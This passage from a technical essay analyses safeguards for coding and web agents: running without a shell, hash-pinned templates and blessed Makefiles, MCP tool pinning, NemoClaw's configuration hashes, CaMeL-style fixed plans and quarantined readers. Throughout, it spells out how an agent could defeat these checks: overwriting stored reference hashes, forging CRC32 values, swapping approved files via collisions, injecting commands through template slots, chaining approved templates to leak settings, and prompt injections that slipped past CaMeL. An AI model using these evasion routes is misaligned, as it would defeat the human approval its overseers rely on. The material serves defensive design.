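Tame tools alone solved 27.0% of tasks, about two thirds of the 41.7% that L3M solved with a shell. Eisenach and colleagues call this result promising. The loss looks larger when counting attempts instead of tasks, with 18 successes against 34. The sample is small. The 27.0% is 10 of 37 tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 43%. The 41.7% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 37, but it does match 15 of 36, so one task may be missing from that run. Its interval would then be roughly 27% to 58%.

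The tame agent could still run some code. When an L3M agent notices that it keeps repeating a series of steps, it can write them as a program, which the harness runs with no more permissions than the agent already has. Five of the tame agent's 18 successes used such programs. Making them available raised the success rate from 24.3% to 27.0%, or one extra task. The prompt didn't encourage their use, so this result is only weak evidence of how much they could help.

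Reviewing shell calls made no measurable difference to success, but it nearly doubled the number of model calls in a successful attempt and added three to five minutes. The reviewer was a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On these tasks, a builder who can afford the extra model calls would do better to review shell calls than to remove the shell.

Claude Code scored about 18 points higher than L3M with a shell, a larger difference than the shell made within L3M. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap to an untuned harness, but Claude Code's shell could also reach the network, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns, removing a component measures its value only in the configuration tested, so the shell could help more or less in a better harness.

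SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench also require different results. A SWE-bench agent submits edited files, which it can produce without running anything. Terminal-Bench grades the state in which the agent leaves a computer, and some states are hard to reach without running commands. Removing the shell in Terminal-Bench takes away a way of acting as well as a source of feedback, so the drop from 41.7% to 27.0% can't be attributed to the loss of feedback alone.

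### Substitutes for running the code

Static checking is the easiest substitute for running code. A type checker reads the code without running it and usually reports errors within seconds. It could find the renamed date function, which is the kind of error that feedback fixes best. But it would probably miss the shift from local to universal time, since both versions return a time, and it doesn't measure speed. *SpecGen* (2026) describes GPU programs that passed static checks and still produced wrong numbers because of subtle mistakes in how they laid out data or added up results.

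Simulated tools let the agent run code against an imitation of the real system. They respond quickly, but somebody has to build and maintain them, and they can only return what their builder expected. A simulation of the date library's old version would still return local time, so the faulty repair would pass. Simulation suits stable services with well-known behaviour, but it is unreliable for third-party software that has just changed.

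Builders can also ask a model to predict the result of a run. The survey by Fu and colleagues discussed earlier describes a system in which a language model works through a program step by step and predicts its test results, with precision and recall above 98% on a set of small Python problems. These problems are far simpler than a repository that depends on dozens of libraries. *SWE-World* (2026) trains models to replace a coding agent's whole environment, though it still grades the final repair by running real tests. Prediction adds the delay of a model call and lacks the independence of a real run, because a model without information about the time change will predict that the faulty repair passes.

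A model can instead judge the quality of the work. *SWE-RM* (2025) uses such judgements in training and argues that they carry information that test results lack, since one failed repair may be much closer to correct than another. The judgements are useful alongside tests, but they are still opinions formed without running the code.

A human who runs the code can return everything the agent would have seen if they copy the full output. If they write only "it still fails", the agent loses the error message and the line number. The delay is the larger problem. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in public records of coding agents. At five minutes per reply, that adds 44 minutes to a job that took Claude Code about 17 to 21 minutes when it could run code freely.

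Running the tests only once would save time but might not help much. When Lin and colleagues gave Codex a budget of one test run, it solved 140 of 200 tasks, seven fewer than with no test runs. Claude Code had the same budget but averaged more than six runs per task, so its result doesn't show the effect of a single run.

### Lessons for later tasks

A test result can help with the current repair, later ones, or both. For example, the repository agent might lack the execution right while the project's test server runs its changes overnight. If the harness adds the results to the agent's notes, they come too late for today's repair but can help the agent avoid the same mistake next week.

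If nobody returns results to the agent, it can store only what it has read or guessed. It wouldn't discover, for example, that two of the project's tests fail when run at the same time.

Agents consult records of earlier runs when they have them. In one experiment from *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), 57.9% of the analysable shell commands accessed files shared among the agents, mostly to read the table of earlier trials. Execution records can also guide lasting changes to the harness. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), such changes raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

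But more experience isn't always better. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, gave agents seven tutorial mazes before a harder one. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents using GPT-5.5 at both settings tested. They helped agents using the newer GPT-5.6-sol at one setting and had small, mixed effects at the other. So an agent that can't yet use its records well may lose less without them than their volume suggests.

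Training can also teach a model how code behaves, before anyone decides what the finished agent may run. *Beyond Code Pairs* (2025) removed execution results from the dialogues used to train an older 13-billion-parameter model to translate Fortran into C++, and its success rate on unit tests fell only from 74.10% to 73.93%. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) trains agents first on repairs made without execution, then on a smaller set verified by execution. Its premise is that leading models already know enough about how code behaves to work out many repairs without running the code.

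If that is right, it helps explain why Claude Code and Codex lost so little on SWE-bench, whose bugs come from well-known Python projects. The repository agent's job is harder in this respect because it often handles library versions released after its model's training ended.

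## Fixed templates and what a checksum proves

A builder can confine the agent to fixed templates, a middle option between forbidding execution and allowing any command. The agent fills in at most a few marked slots in each template. To pin a template, a person approves its exact bytes and the harness records their checksum, so any later edit voids the approval.

Builders can pin several kinds of text, and each leaves something free to change:

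| What the builder pins | Example for the repository agent | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions for sorting bug reports | The model's answer, and any text inserted into the prompt |
| Tool description | The name, purpose and inputs of a library search tool | The program that carries out the search |
| Command pattern | An update command with blanks for library and version | The values in the blanks, and the program that the command starts |
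| Build file | The steps for compiling and testing the project | The source code and the compiler |
| Configuration | Settings that name the model service to contact | The software that reads the settings |

A pinned prompt restricts an agent the least, because a model can respond to the same words in different ways. It's also easy to pin only part of a prompt. L3M, the Amazon harness, records the system prompt at the start of an agent's log, but it also adds a few model-specific notes to each request and doesn't store them in the log. A checksum of the recorded prompt wouldn't cover those notes.

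### What a cryptographic hash detects

The usual checksum for this purpose is SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. It turns a file of any length into 256 bits, which people normally write as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same value, and changing a single character gives a completely different one:

| Text (no line break at the end) | First 16 digits of its SHA-256 value |
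|---|---|
| test | 9f86d081884c7d65 |
| Test | 532eaabd9574880d |

Two different files can share a checksum, because there are more possible files than checksums. Checksums still offer protection because such pairs are hard to find. With SHA-256, a forger would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match a particular approved file by trial and error. A forger who writes both files needs only about 2¹²⁸, because any matching pair will do. Agents often write the files that people approve, so an agent could use this easier attack to submit a harmless file and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same checksum. Researchers have produced matching pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, but nobody has published one for SHA-256.

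Some checksums don't resist forgery. CRC32, which ZIP files use to detect damage, is a 32-bit value. Random damage has about one chance in four billion of leaving it unchanged, so CRC32 works well against accidents. But its arithmetic is linear, so anyone can calculate four bytes that cancel an edit's effect on the checksum. An agent could change a command in an approved file and restore the original CRC32 value almost instantly by putting those four bytes in a comment.

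### Four conditions for the check to protect anything

Suppose a person approves a template and the harness stores its hash as the reference value. Later the harness reads the template, hashes it, and runs it if the two values match. A match shows only that the bytes just read produce the stored value. The builder wants to conclude that the computer will do nothing the person didn't approve, and that takes four further conditions:

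1. The agent cannot write the reference value. Otherwise it can edit the template, hash the new version and overwrite the stored value, and the check will pass.
2. The hash covers everything that will run. If an approved build file calls a release script and the hash covers only the build file, the agent can leave the build file alone and edit the script.
3. The bytes checked are the bytes used. A process that the agent left running could replace the file after the harness checks it and before the harness runs it. To prevent this, the harness can copy the file to a place the agent can't write, then hash and run that copy.
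4. Slot values cannot smuggle in new commands. Take a template that installs a named library through a command shell. If the agent supplies a library name followed by a semicolon and a second command, the shell runs both. The template's hash hasn't changed.

The harness can remove the semicolon problem by passing the value directly to the installer as a single argument, without a command shell. But the installer may interpret some values as options. Python's package installer, for example, downloads from a different server if given a value that begins with "--index-url=". The harness therefore also has to check each value against a list or a strict pattern.

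Prompts have no reliable equivalent of passing a value as a single argument, because the model reads the inserted text and the instructions together. Eisenach and colleagues instead restrict what the model can return. In one pattern for L3M, a small program gives an untrusted web page to a fresh model with no file or network access and asks whether the page reports a particular kind of bug. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and turns any other reply into "unclear". Only that word reaches the agent that can act. A choice among three words carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, which is too little to hold a command. The page can still cause a wrong answer, and the agent may act on it.

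### L3M's blessed build files

L3M applies these ideas to Makefiles, text files that list the commands for building a project. A person must "bless" a Makefile before an agent can run it:

1. The agent edits the Makefile.
2. A person reads the result and runs the bless command, which no agent can run. The command hashes the Makefile, the files it literally includes and the scripts its commands call.
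3. L3M stores the approval in a part of its Git repository that no agent session can write.
4. When the agent requests a build, the harness checks that the bytes are unchanged and runs the file. It accepts no arguments from the model, so there are no slots to abuse.
5. After any edit, the harness refuses to run the file until a person blesses it again.

The harness runs a blessed file without further review. If the agent runs the build 40 times between edits, the person reads the file once instead of answering 40 prompts. That should help with the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among Claude Code users, although Eisenach and colleagues don't test whether people read a Makefile more carefully than a permission prompt.

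The stored approval is only as safe as the repository that holds it. An agent with an unsandboxed shell could tamper with that repository, and L3M withholds such a shell unless a human grants it. A Makefile can also compute the name of an included file while it runs. Hashing only the files it names literally would miss that file, so the harness has to reject such includes or resolve them before hashing.

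Approval can also fail if the agent edits the file after the person reads it but before the bless command hashes it, because the harness then records the hash of a version nobody has read. The safest arrangement is to show the person a frozen copy and hash that copy.

Tests are a bigger problem for the repository agent, because a blessed Makefile can start the project's test suite, but the tests then run code the agent has just changed. If the hash covered that code too, every attempted repair would need a new blessing. The test run therefore still needs a sandbox, since the blessing fixes only how the tests start.

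L3M also offers a version in which the agent writes a restricted kind of Makefile. The harness generates every command from it and sends all output to one build folder. No human has to approve the result because the harness can undo it.

### Keeping writing apart from running

Eisenach and colleagues model this arrangement on a rule for computer memory called W^X, short for "write xor execute". An operating system divides a program's memory into pages and records whether the program may read, write or execute each one. Under W^X, no page is writable and executable at the same time.

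The rule blocks a common attack. Suppose a program copies a network message into memory without checking its length. An attacker sends a message that contains machine code and is long enough to overwrite neighbouring data, including the address of the program's next instruction. The new address points to the attacker's code. That code sits in a writable page, so under W^X the processor does not execute it, and the program usually crashes.

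A memory page can still be writable first and executable later. Web browsers, for example, make this switch when they compile JavaScript. Security then depends on who controls the switch. For a Makefile, L3M gives that control to a person. The agent writes the file, the person approves its exact bytes, and the executor runs only those bytes.

The staged builds described earlier extend this to two agents, a builder and a runner. The parent agent that created them passes the finished program to the runner by its hash. The runner gets the program as a read-only file, has no network access, and can write only to a fresh output folder, so a malicious instruction that reaches it cannot alter the program or send data over the network.

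This hand-off gives weaker assurance than a blessed Makefile, because it can pass along a program nobody has read. The hash shows only that the runner received the program the parent selected, not that the program is safe or came from source code a person reviewed. If the parent hands over every finished build automatically, a malicious build will still run, though only inside the runner's sandbox.

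The separation is also incomplete, because compiling itself runs some code. L3M always reserves blessing for humans, but it doesn't require users to split building and running between two agents. For builds in containers (isolated environments that package a program with what it needs), Eisenach and colleagues assume, without proof, that the container software enforces the plan it receives.

Attackers got around W^X by chaining fragments of code that a program already had permission to execute. Agents could do something similar with approved templates. If one template copies a settings file into a folder and another publishes that folder, the agent can leak the settings without changing a byte of either template.

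### Pinned tool definitions

Tool definitions are harder to pin than build files, because someone else often controls the program behind them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which outside servers offer tools to agents. For each tool, a server publishes a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. After a user approves a tool, its publisher can release a new version that makes it harmful, which security researchers call a rug pull.

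Even a well-meant update can widen what an agent may do. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, give the example of Desktop Commander, a server with a tool for running commands. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the command shell. Every old request still worked, but a safety rule written for commands in one shell might not recognize a dangerous command in another.

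Ameur and his co-authors surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for new approval when a tool's schema starts to accept more input, though they couldn't determine what two of them do. The scanner mcp-scan hashed only the tool's description, so a new input alone would not have changed the hash.

Pinning the whole definition would catch these changes, but it would also produce many requests for approval. Ameur and colleagues counted how often different rules would ask a user to approve an existing tool again, using 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers:

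| When the client asks again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The new schema might accept input values that the old one didn't | 645 |
| The new schema rejects requests that used to work | 617 |

Third-party servers accounted for 1,895 of the 2,004 requests, or about eight for each new release. The sample is small and favours official and popular servers, so this rate can't be generalised to MCP as a whole. With eight requests per release, users could still start approving them out of habit.

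The last rule in the table triggers slightly fewer prompts than the one above it, but for the wrong changes. It triggers no prompt when old requests still work, as they did with Desktop Commander. Of the 580 changes it allowed without a prompt, 412 permitted new input values. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs.

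Their own rule, which produces the 645 requests, triggers a request for these changes but not for edits that only reword a description or narrow the inputs. But deciding whether a schema accepts anything new is much harder than comparing two hashes. In a test on 600 artificial schema changes, 330 gave the agent more freedom, and an earlier version of the rule missed 27 of those. Hashing the schema would have flagged all 600, including the 270 that gave the agent no new freedom. The corrected rule caught all 330 but still triggered requests for 123 of the other 270.

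None of these rules can detect a change in the program if the definition stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven began to respond differently even though their version numbers stayed pinned, three of them after a reinstall of the same versions. The changes need not be malicious. For instance, a reinstall can bring in newer copies of other libraries unless those are pinned too.

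ProbeID tries to detect such changes by checking behaviour. When a user admits a tool, ProbeID stores the tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Later it repeats a secret selection of those inputs and compares the answers. In one experiment, each check used 32 test inputs, and for eight of the altered tools only 0.6% of checks wrongly accepted the tool. Two others always passed because none of the stored inputs exposed the change. ProbeID also can't detect a tool that gives the right answers while secretly copying the user's data elsewhere.

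According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, the MCP registry keeps versions of server descriptions, package names and network addresses, but not of tool definitions. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign each definition with a private key and give it a version number. Unlike a plain hash, a signature shows who issued the definition. The definition can also include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool, so that a change in that description triggers a new approval. But a dishonest provider can change the service without changing its formal description. When a tool runs on someone else's server, the user has no copy of the program to hash, so pinning can't cover everything that will run.

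### Hash-verified configuration in NemoClaw

An agent that can edit its own configuration files may be able to loosen the restrictions that depend on them. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, inside a sandbox. NVIDIA's promotional page *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes the agent's configuration folder as immutable and hash-verified, but its technical documentation, *Understand Filesystem Controls*, describes a weaker default.

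By default, the agent can write to its configuration file, and its user account also owns the file that holds the reference hash. The agent could, for example, change the configuration to send its model requests to an attacker's server. NVIDIA acknowledges that this hash can't prove the configuration is untampered, and NemoClaw starts even if the hash doesn't match. NemoClaw enforces the hash only when the administrator account owns the hash file and the file is read-only. The default may have changed since NVIDIA published the promotional page, but anyone relying on the hash should check who owns the file.

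Changing the permissions on each file isn't enough to lock the configuration, because on Linux a program that already has a file open for writing can usually keep writing to it afterwards. NemoClaw's locking procedure therefore replaces each protected file with a fresh copy, which the program can't reach through the file it already has open.

NemoClaw can also store the hashes of locked files outside the sandbox. These can reveal that an intruder with administrator rights edited a file, even if the intruder then restored its original permissions. But if someone altered the file before NemoClaw recorded the hash, the hash will match the altered version. NVIDIA recommends rebuilding an older sandbox from a known-good state before trusting a new hash.

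The same weakness affects NemoClaw's network rules, which allow only certain programs to reach a given address. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* explains that the sandbox software hashes each program on first use and blocks it if the hash later changes. This catches a replacement made during a session, but not one made before the program's first use. It also gives little protection if the approved program is Python, because the hash covers only the Python interpreter, which stays the same whatever script the agent runs.

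NemoClaw checks one more hash before any agent starts. It verifies the blueprint, the program that sets up the sandbox, and stops the launch if the hash doesn't match (NVIDIA, *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?*, 2026). This protects the blueprint between publication and launch, but not configuration files that the agent can change afterwards.

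### When the approved template is wrong

These safeguards could protect a bad template. Suppose an approved Makefile contains a clean-up command that deletes everything in a folder, and takes the folder's name from a setting. If someone forgets the setting, the command may try to delete everything on the disk instead. The harness will still run the command because the Makefile's hash matches.

I think this objection is right about what a hash can establish.

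A matching checksum proves that a file hasn't changed since it was pinned, but the file may have been wrong from the start. Eisenach and colleagues accept this limit for L3M, whose harness can enforce a person's choice but can't ensure that the choice is a good one. The original review therefore has to find the mistakes, because pinning only preserves the version that was approved.

Pinning makes a more thorough review worthwhile, since one review covers every later run of the same bytes. Two people could read the Makefile separately, or run it first on a disposable copy of the project with some settings missing. If someone finds a fault later, they can use the hash to find every machine that has the faulty version.

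The reviewer still has to understand what the template will do, and the agent may have written it. Some invisible characters make text appear on screen in a different order from the one the computer processes, so a reviewer can approve the exact file that will run and still misread it. The review tool should show these characters or reject the file.

A template's effect can also change while its bytes stay the same. A command to install the latest version of a library may download safe code today and malicious code next month. The builder can prevent this by pinning the hash of each library as well, but the project then keeps any security flaws in those versions until someone approves an update. For the repository agent, which mainly updates libraries, nearly every task would change a pinned file and require another review.

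## What fixed templates and fixed plans rule out

A checksum keeps a template unchanged, whether the template covers only the format of a single command or a whole plan from the first step to the last. The more of the job the template covers, the less the agent can adapt when the job turns out differently than the builder expected.

### From free-form code to fixed tools

Agents in high energy physics span nearly the whole range. Menzo and colleagues list 31 systems by the kind of interface each one works through:

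| Interface | What the agent writes | What stays fixed | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Its own code and commands | Little or nothing in the calculation itself | 12 |
| Structured handoffs | Its own code and commands | The format of what one stage passes to the next | 7 |
| Fixed backend | Settings, commands or short scripts for existing software | The software that does the calculation | 4 |
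| Tools, valid by rejection | Calls to listed functions, which software checks afterwards | The functions and the format of a call | 6 |
| Tools, valid by construction | Calls to listed functions, which can't come out in the wrong format | The functions and the format of a call | 2 |

The last two differ in when software enforces the format. In a valid-by-rejection system, the software returns an error after the language model finishes a call that breaks the format, for example by putting a word where a number belongs. In a valid-by-construction system, the software blocks any part of the call that would break the format while the model is still writing it.

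Suppose the repository agent has an update tool that accepts only versions on an approved list, and the list doesn't include the version it needs. If the tool rejects invalid calls, the agent can request that version, get an error and report that the version is missing. If the agent can only construct valid calls, it must pick another version once it has started the call, unless the list includes an option such as "none of these".

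Neither method can detect a request that has the right format but is physically meaningless, so one of the surveyed systems, GRACE, also checks values against physical constraints. Menzo and colleagues add that experts still have to validate each tool beforehand, and people have to check how the agent combines the tools.

Menzo and colleagues' rule for choosing an interface is to use free-form code while a method is still changing and a fixed operation once it has settled. The agent still decides when to use a fixed operation and what to combine it with. This reduces checking, because someone has to validate free-form code every time an agent writes it. They offer the rule as a design principle, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the settled parts of a job can be separated from the unsettled ones.

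### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

An ordinary agent reads the latest result before choosing its next action, so an instruction planted in a web page reaches the model just as it decides what to do. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a plan-then-execute design, in which a planner turns the user's request into a list of steps and an executor carries them out. The planner finishes before any tool returns outside text, so that text can't add a step. The design can also limit the executor to the tool for its current step, so that it can't send email while adding up a bill, for example.

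Outside text can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. Suppose the plan is to find a company's latest report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can't make the agent call a different tool, but can get a phishing message into the summary.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds controls on that data. *ToolFence* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. If a user asks for a summary of the newest bug report to go to a colleague named Julie, CaMeL works as follows:

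1. A privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python-like program that fetches the report, has it summarized and sends the summary to Julie.
2. A restricted interpreter runs the program.
3. The report arrives as the value of a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
4. To get the summary, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the report but has no tools.
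5. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The summary carries the report's record with it.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy might, for instance, forbid emailing private data to anyone who has no right to read it.

If the bug report contains the sentence "send the customer list to this address", that sentence may appear in Julie's summary. But the program has no step that sends the customer list, and text in the report can't add one.

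Much of CaMeL's protection comes from the policy in step 6. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with the policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against a system using the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Two other attacks in those reruns got around the fixed plan itself. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction in a loop and had a branch for every tool. The program never changed, but it was so general that whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions.

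CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each using CaMeL. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent both handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the extra email.

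The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On the paper's own benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no policies, so the results cover the agents' choice of actions, not the leaks that policies are meant to stop.

### What a fixed plan costs

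AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 everyday tasks, such as sending messages and making reservations. Groups other than CaMeL's designers have rerun CaMeL on it. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of the released code completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. SecureClaw's own defence, which lets the agent keep choosing actions as it goes, completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured about 30% for CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini, less than half of what the same model achieved with no defence.

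According to Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, only 6 of the 97 tasks require replanning or a change of policy. The need to replan can therefore account for at most 6 of the 68 failures in the SecureClaw rerun.

Many of the others probably occur because it is hard to write a complete program before seeing any data. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that its programs usually retrieved the right information but stopped, without raising an error, before finishing the user's task. An agent that could see the result might have noticed the missing step and carried on.

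Better models should make fewer such mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that multi-CaMeL tended to reduce performance less as models became more capable, and only modestly for the strongest. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much CaMeL would reduce the performance of a current frontier model.

A better model can't make up for a fixed plan on tasks that need replanning, and AgentDojo contains too few of these tasks to measure how much is lost. Xiang and colleagues give debugging as an example, because nobody can know in advance which files and logs the agent will have to read, change or run. Even a missing dependency or an outdated function can break a fixed plan, and such problems are the usual reasons for giving the repository agent a job.

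*Kaer* (2026) restores some replanning while limiting what the planner can learn from a failure. The system's builder sets a fixed list of failure conditions before deployment, and only conditions on the list can influence a revised plan. With 16 entries, each report could carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In the date-library repair, "missing function" could lead to a useful new plan, but "test failed" would prompt another attempt without revealing that the times were an hour off.

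### Compiling web tasks into programs

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that web agents should use fixed programs by default. In their compile-and-execute design, a model writes a program for the task before it sees any content from the website. The model can revise the program and test it against made-up responses, but once the program starts, nothing on the site can change the program's instructions.

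The program has to call named functions with known effects, such as "search products" or "add to cart", instead of using mouse clicks. A click at the same spot can open a product page, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on what the page shows.

To estimate how much work would fit, six people labelled the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on simulated websites:

| What the task needs | Tasks | Share |
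|---|---|---|
| A fixed program with no model calls | 699 | 81% |
| A fixed program that calls a quarantined model | 161 | 19% |
| New planning while the task runs | 0 | 0% |

The share varied by site. On GitLab, which hosts software projects, 185 of 204 tasks fitted a program with no model calls, compared with 2 of 23 on Wikipedia, where the answers are mostly in prose.

Model calls restore the ability to interpret text. A program can use them to find the number of slots in a product description, recognize a dissatisfied customer or work out that "Liberty Bell city" means Philadelphia. But they also let the text influence the result. If a program asks a model whether a code change is valid and merges it on a "yes", an instruction planted in the text can make the model answer "yes". The attacker can't make the program delete the repository, because the program has no step that does this,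 but may only want the bad change merged.

The 0% in the table is less impressive than it looks, because nobody ran an agent on these tasks and the labellers assumed that every site offered a complete, trustworthy set of functions. WebArena's forum software offers 16 functions, which are enough for only 33% of the 129 forum tasks. The labellers also counted a task as needing new planning only if its steps depended on instructions that the agent would discover along the way, so they left out tasks in which the agent only has to recover from a surprise.

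Piet and colleagues give an example of such a surprise. A search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description omits the word "tracker". An ordinary agent gets the empty result and tries "COVID location". A compiled program stops unless it already contains instructions for handling an empty result.

They suggest three safe responses to an unforeseen failure. The program can stop and report it, or the model can write a new program from trusted information such as an error code and the user's clarification. The user can instead let the agent continue step by step with fewer permissions. They think an ordinary agent is the better choice from the start for exploratory work, sites that change often and jobs that span many sites.

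Repairing code creates a further problem for this design. A fixed program could install the new library, run the tests, ask a quarantined model for a patch and run the tests again. The steps would never change, but the second test run would execute the patch, which is new code. The interpreter that Piet and colleagues propose forbids running code that appears during the task. If a builder made an exception for patches, an instruction planted in the release notes could lead the model to write a harmful patch, which the computer would then run.

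### How much of a program a search may edit

Two systems from Google DeepMind give some evidence on how the size of the editable part affects discovery. In both, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go back into the model's prompt.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented the earlier system, FunSearch. One of its problems, the cap set problem, is to find the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. A fixed skeleton builds the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't break the rule. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

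The skeleton limits which programs FunSearch can find, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that it improved results overall. Without the skeleton, the model would also have to write routine code, and a mistake there could break the whole program.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can change hundreds of lines throughout a file, whereas FunSearch changed one function of up to 10 or 20 lines. To test whether this mattered, Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for faster ways to multiply matrices, both with full freedom and when allowed to change only the loss function, the formula that measures how far a candidate is from a correct method. The restricted version did worse. They call the improvement from full-file editing significant, but show it only as curves averaged over three runs per target, without giving the numbers.

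This experiment appears to isolate the effect of the restriction, since Novikov and colleagues mention no other change between the two versions. A direct comparison of FunSearch with AlphaEvolve would also reflect a better model, richer prompts and a different number of attempts. But the experiment covers only one task and one choice of editable part. The code outside the loss function stayed unchanged, so the restriction might have hurt the results less with a better starting program. In one successful search, AlphaEvolve also modified the optimizer, the initial weights and the range of settings to try, which the restricted version could not change.

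The two findings are compatible if a skeleton helps a weak model avoid mistakes but holds back a stronger one. FunSearch used a fast, relatively weak model and about a million samples, while AlphaEvolve used stronger models and needed only thousands. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by giving weak and strong models both amounts of freedom. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) again fixes the outer search procedure and has the model write three functions within it, to split the problem into easier pieces, so newer work hasn't simply moved towards larger editable parts.

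A narrow slot can also be valuable if the builder chooses it well. AlphaEvolve wrote a formula that ranks machines in Google's data centres for each incoming job. The scheduler first rules out machines that can't run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. Google reports that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources. When Google made AlphaEvolve generally available, InfoQ (2026) noted that all the performance figures in the announcement came from Google or its customers.

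### What gets through a quarantined reader

L3M, the quarantined-reader pattern described earlier, restricts what the agent can learn from outside text rather than what it can write. The agent asks a question about a web page and receives only "yes", "no" or "unclear", an answer that Eisenach and colleagues count as at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

Twenty replies have 3²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.5 billion, and carry at most

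20 × log₂ 3 ≈ 31.7 bits,

which is slightly less than four bytes. This still holds if the agent chooses each question after seeing the earlier replies, because every reply still has only three possible values.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The builder fixes the three words before the model reads the page, and the program turns everything else into "unclear", including failures.
- The time a reply takes reveals nothing about the page.
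- The agent has no other route to the text. If it also opens the page itself, or another agent quotes the page to it, the bound no longer applies.

A few bits can still cause serious harm. If the agent asks "is this fix urgent enough to release without testing?" and acts on the answer, a single false "yes" releases an untested fix. The bound limits how many outcomes the page can select, and the builder has to make sure that each of them is acceptable.

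Eisenach and colleagues use similar reasoning to limit leaks. In their example, one agent can read private source code but has no network access. It can send messages to a second agent, which has network access but can't read the code. If the messages total exactly k bytes, the second agent can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however much it sends out. This assumes that nothing else passes between the agents, including hints in the timing of messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit. Even a 100-byte message could hold a 256-bit secret key, since it carries 800 bits.

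The quarantined reader keeps the repository agent from seeing most of what makes a bug report useful. Suppose a user reports that appointments have been an hour off since the last update, but only in summer, and includes an error log, steps to reproduce the fault and a workaround. The agent can ask whether the report concerns the date library and whether it mentions time zones, but it can't read the log, follow the steps or try the workaround. A 2,000-character log is 16,000 bits as plain text, and conveying it would take over 10,000 replies.

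The agent could instead use its questions to find the faulty line. In a project with 500 files of 2,000 lines each, nine yes-or-no questions can identify the file and eleven more can identify the line, which uses up all twenty. But the agent has to know that it needs a line number. If the only clue is "in summer", the agent will get that clue only if it thinks to ask about seasons.

The program could instead accept a file name from the project's own list and a line number in the valid range, which together allow a million different replies. One such reply carries at most log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. It gives the agent the same location as the twenty questions, with less room for influence than their 31.7 bits. A malicious report could still send the agent to the wrong line, and the agent still wouldn't learn about the summer, because the allowed replies don't include seasons.

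### Whether a larger library restores openness

One reply to these objections is that the builder only needs more templates. With 200 templates, an agent can form 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, different ten-step sequences. The WebArena labels support this reply for routine work, because a complete set of functions would, by the labellers' definition, cover all 860 tasks.

But combining templates can't add an operation that none of them contains. If no template can convert between time zones, none of the 10²³ sequences can either. Large libraries have such gaps too. GitLab offers hundreds of functions to outside programs, but Piet and colleagues found tasks that a user can complete only through the website, such as generating the token for a private news feed.

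Large libraries are also harder to use. Menzo and colleagues point out that tool descriptions take up space in the model's input and that overlapping tools are hard to choose between. Piet and colleagues reduce this problem by searching short summaries first and loading full descriptions only for the likely candidates.

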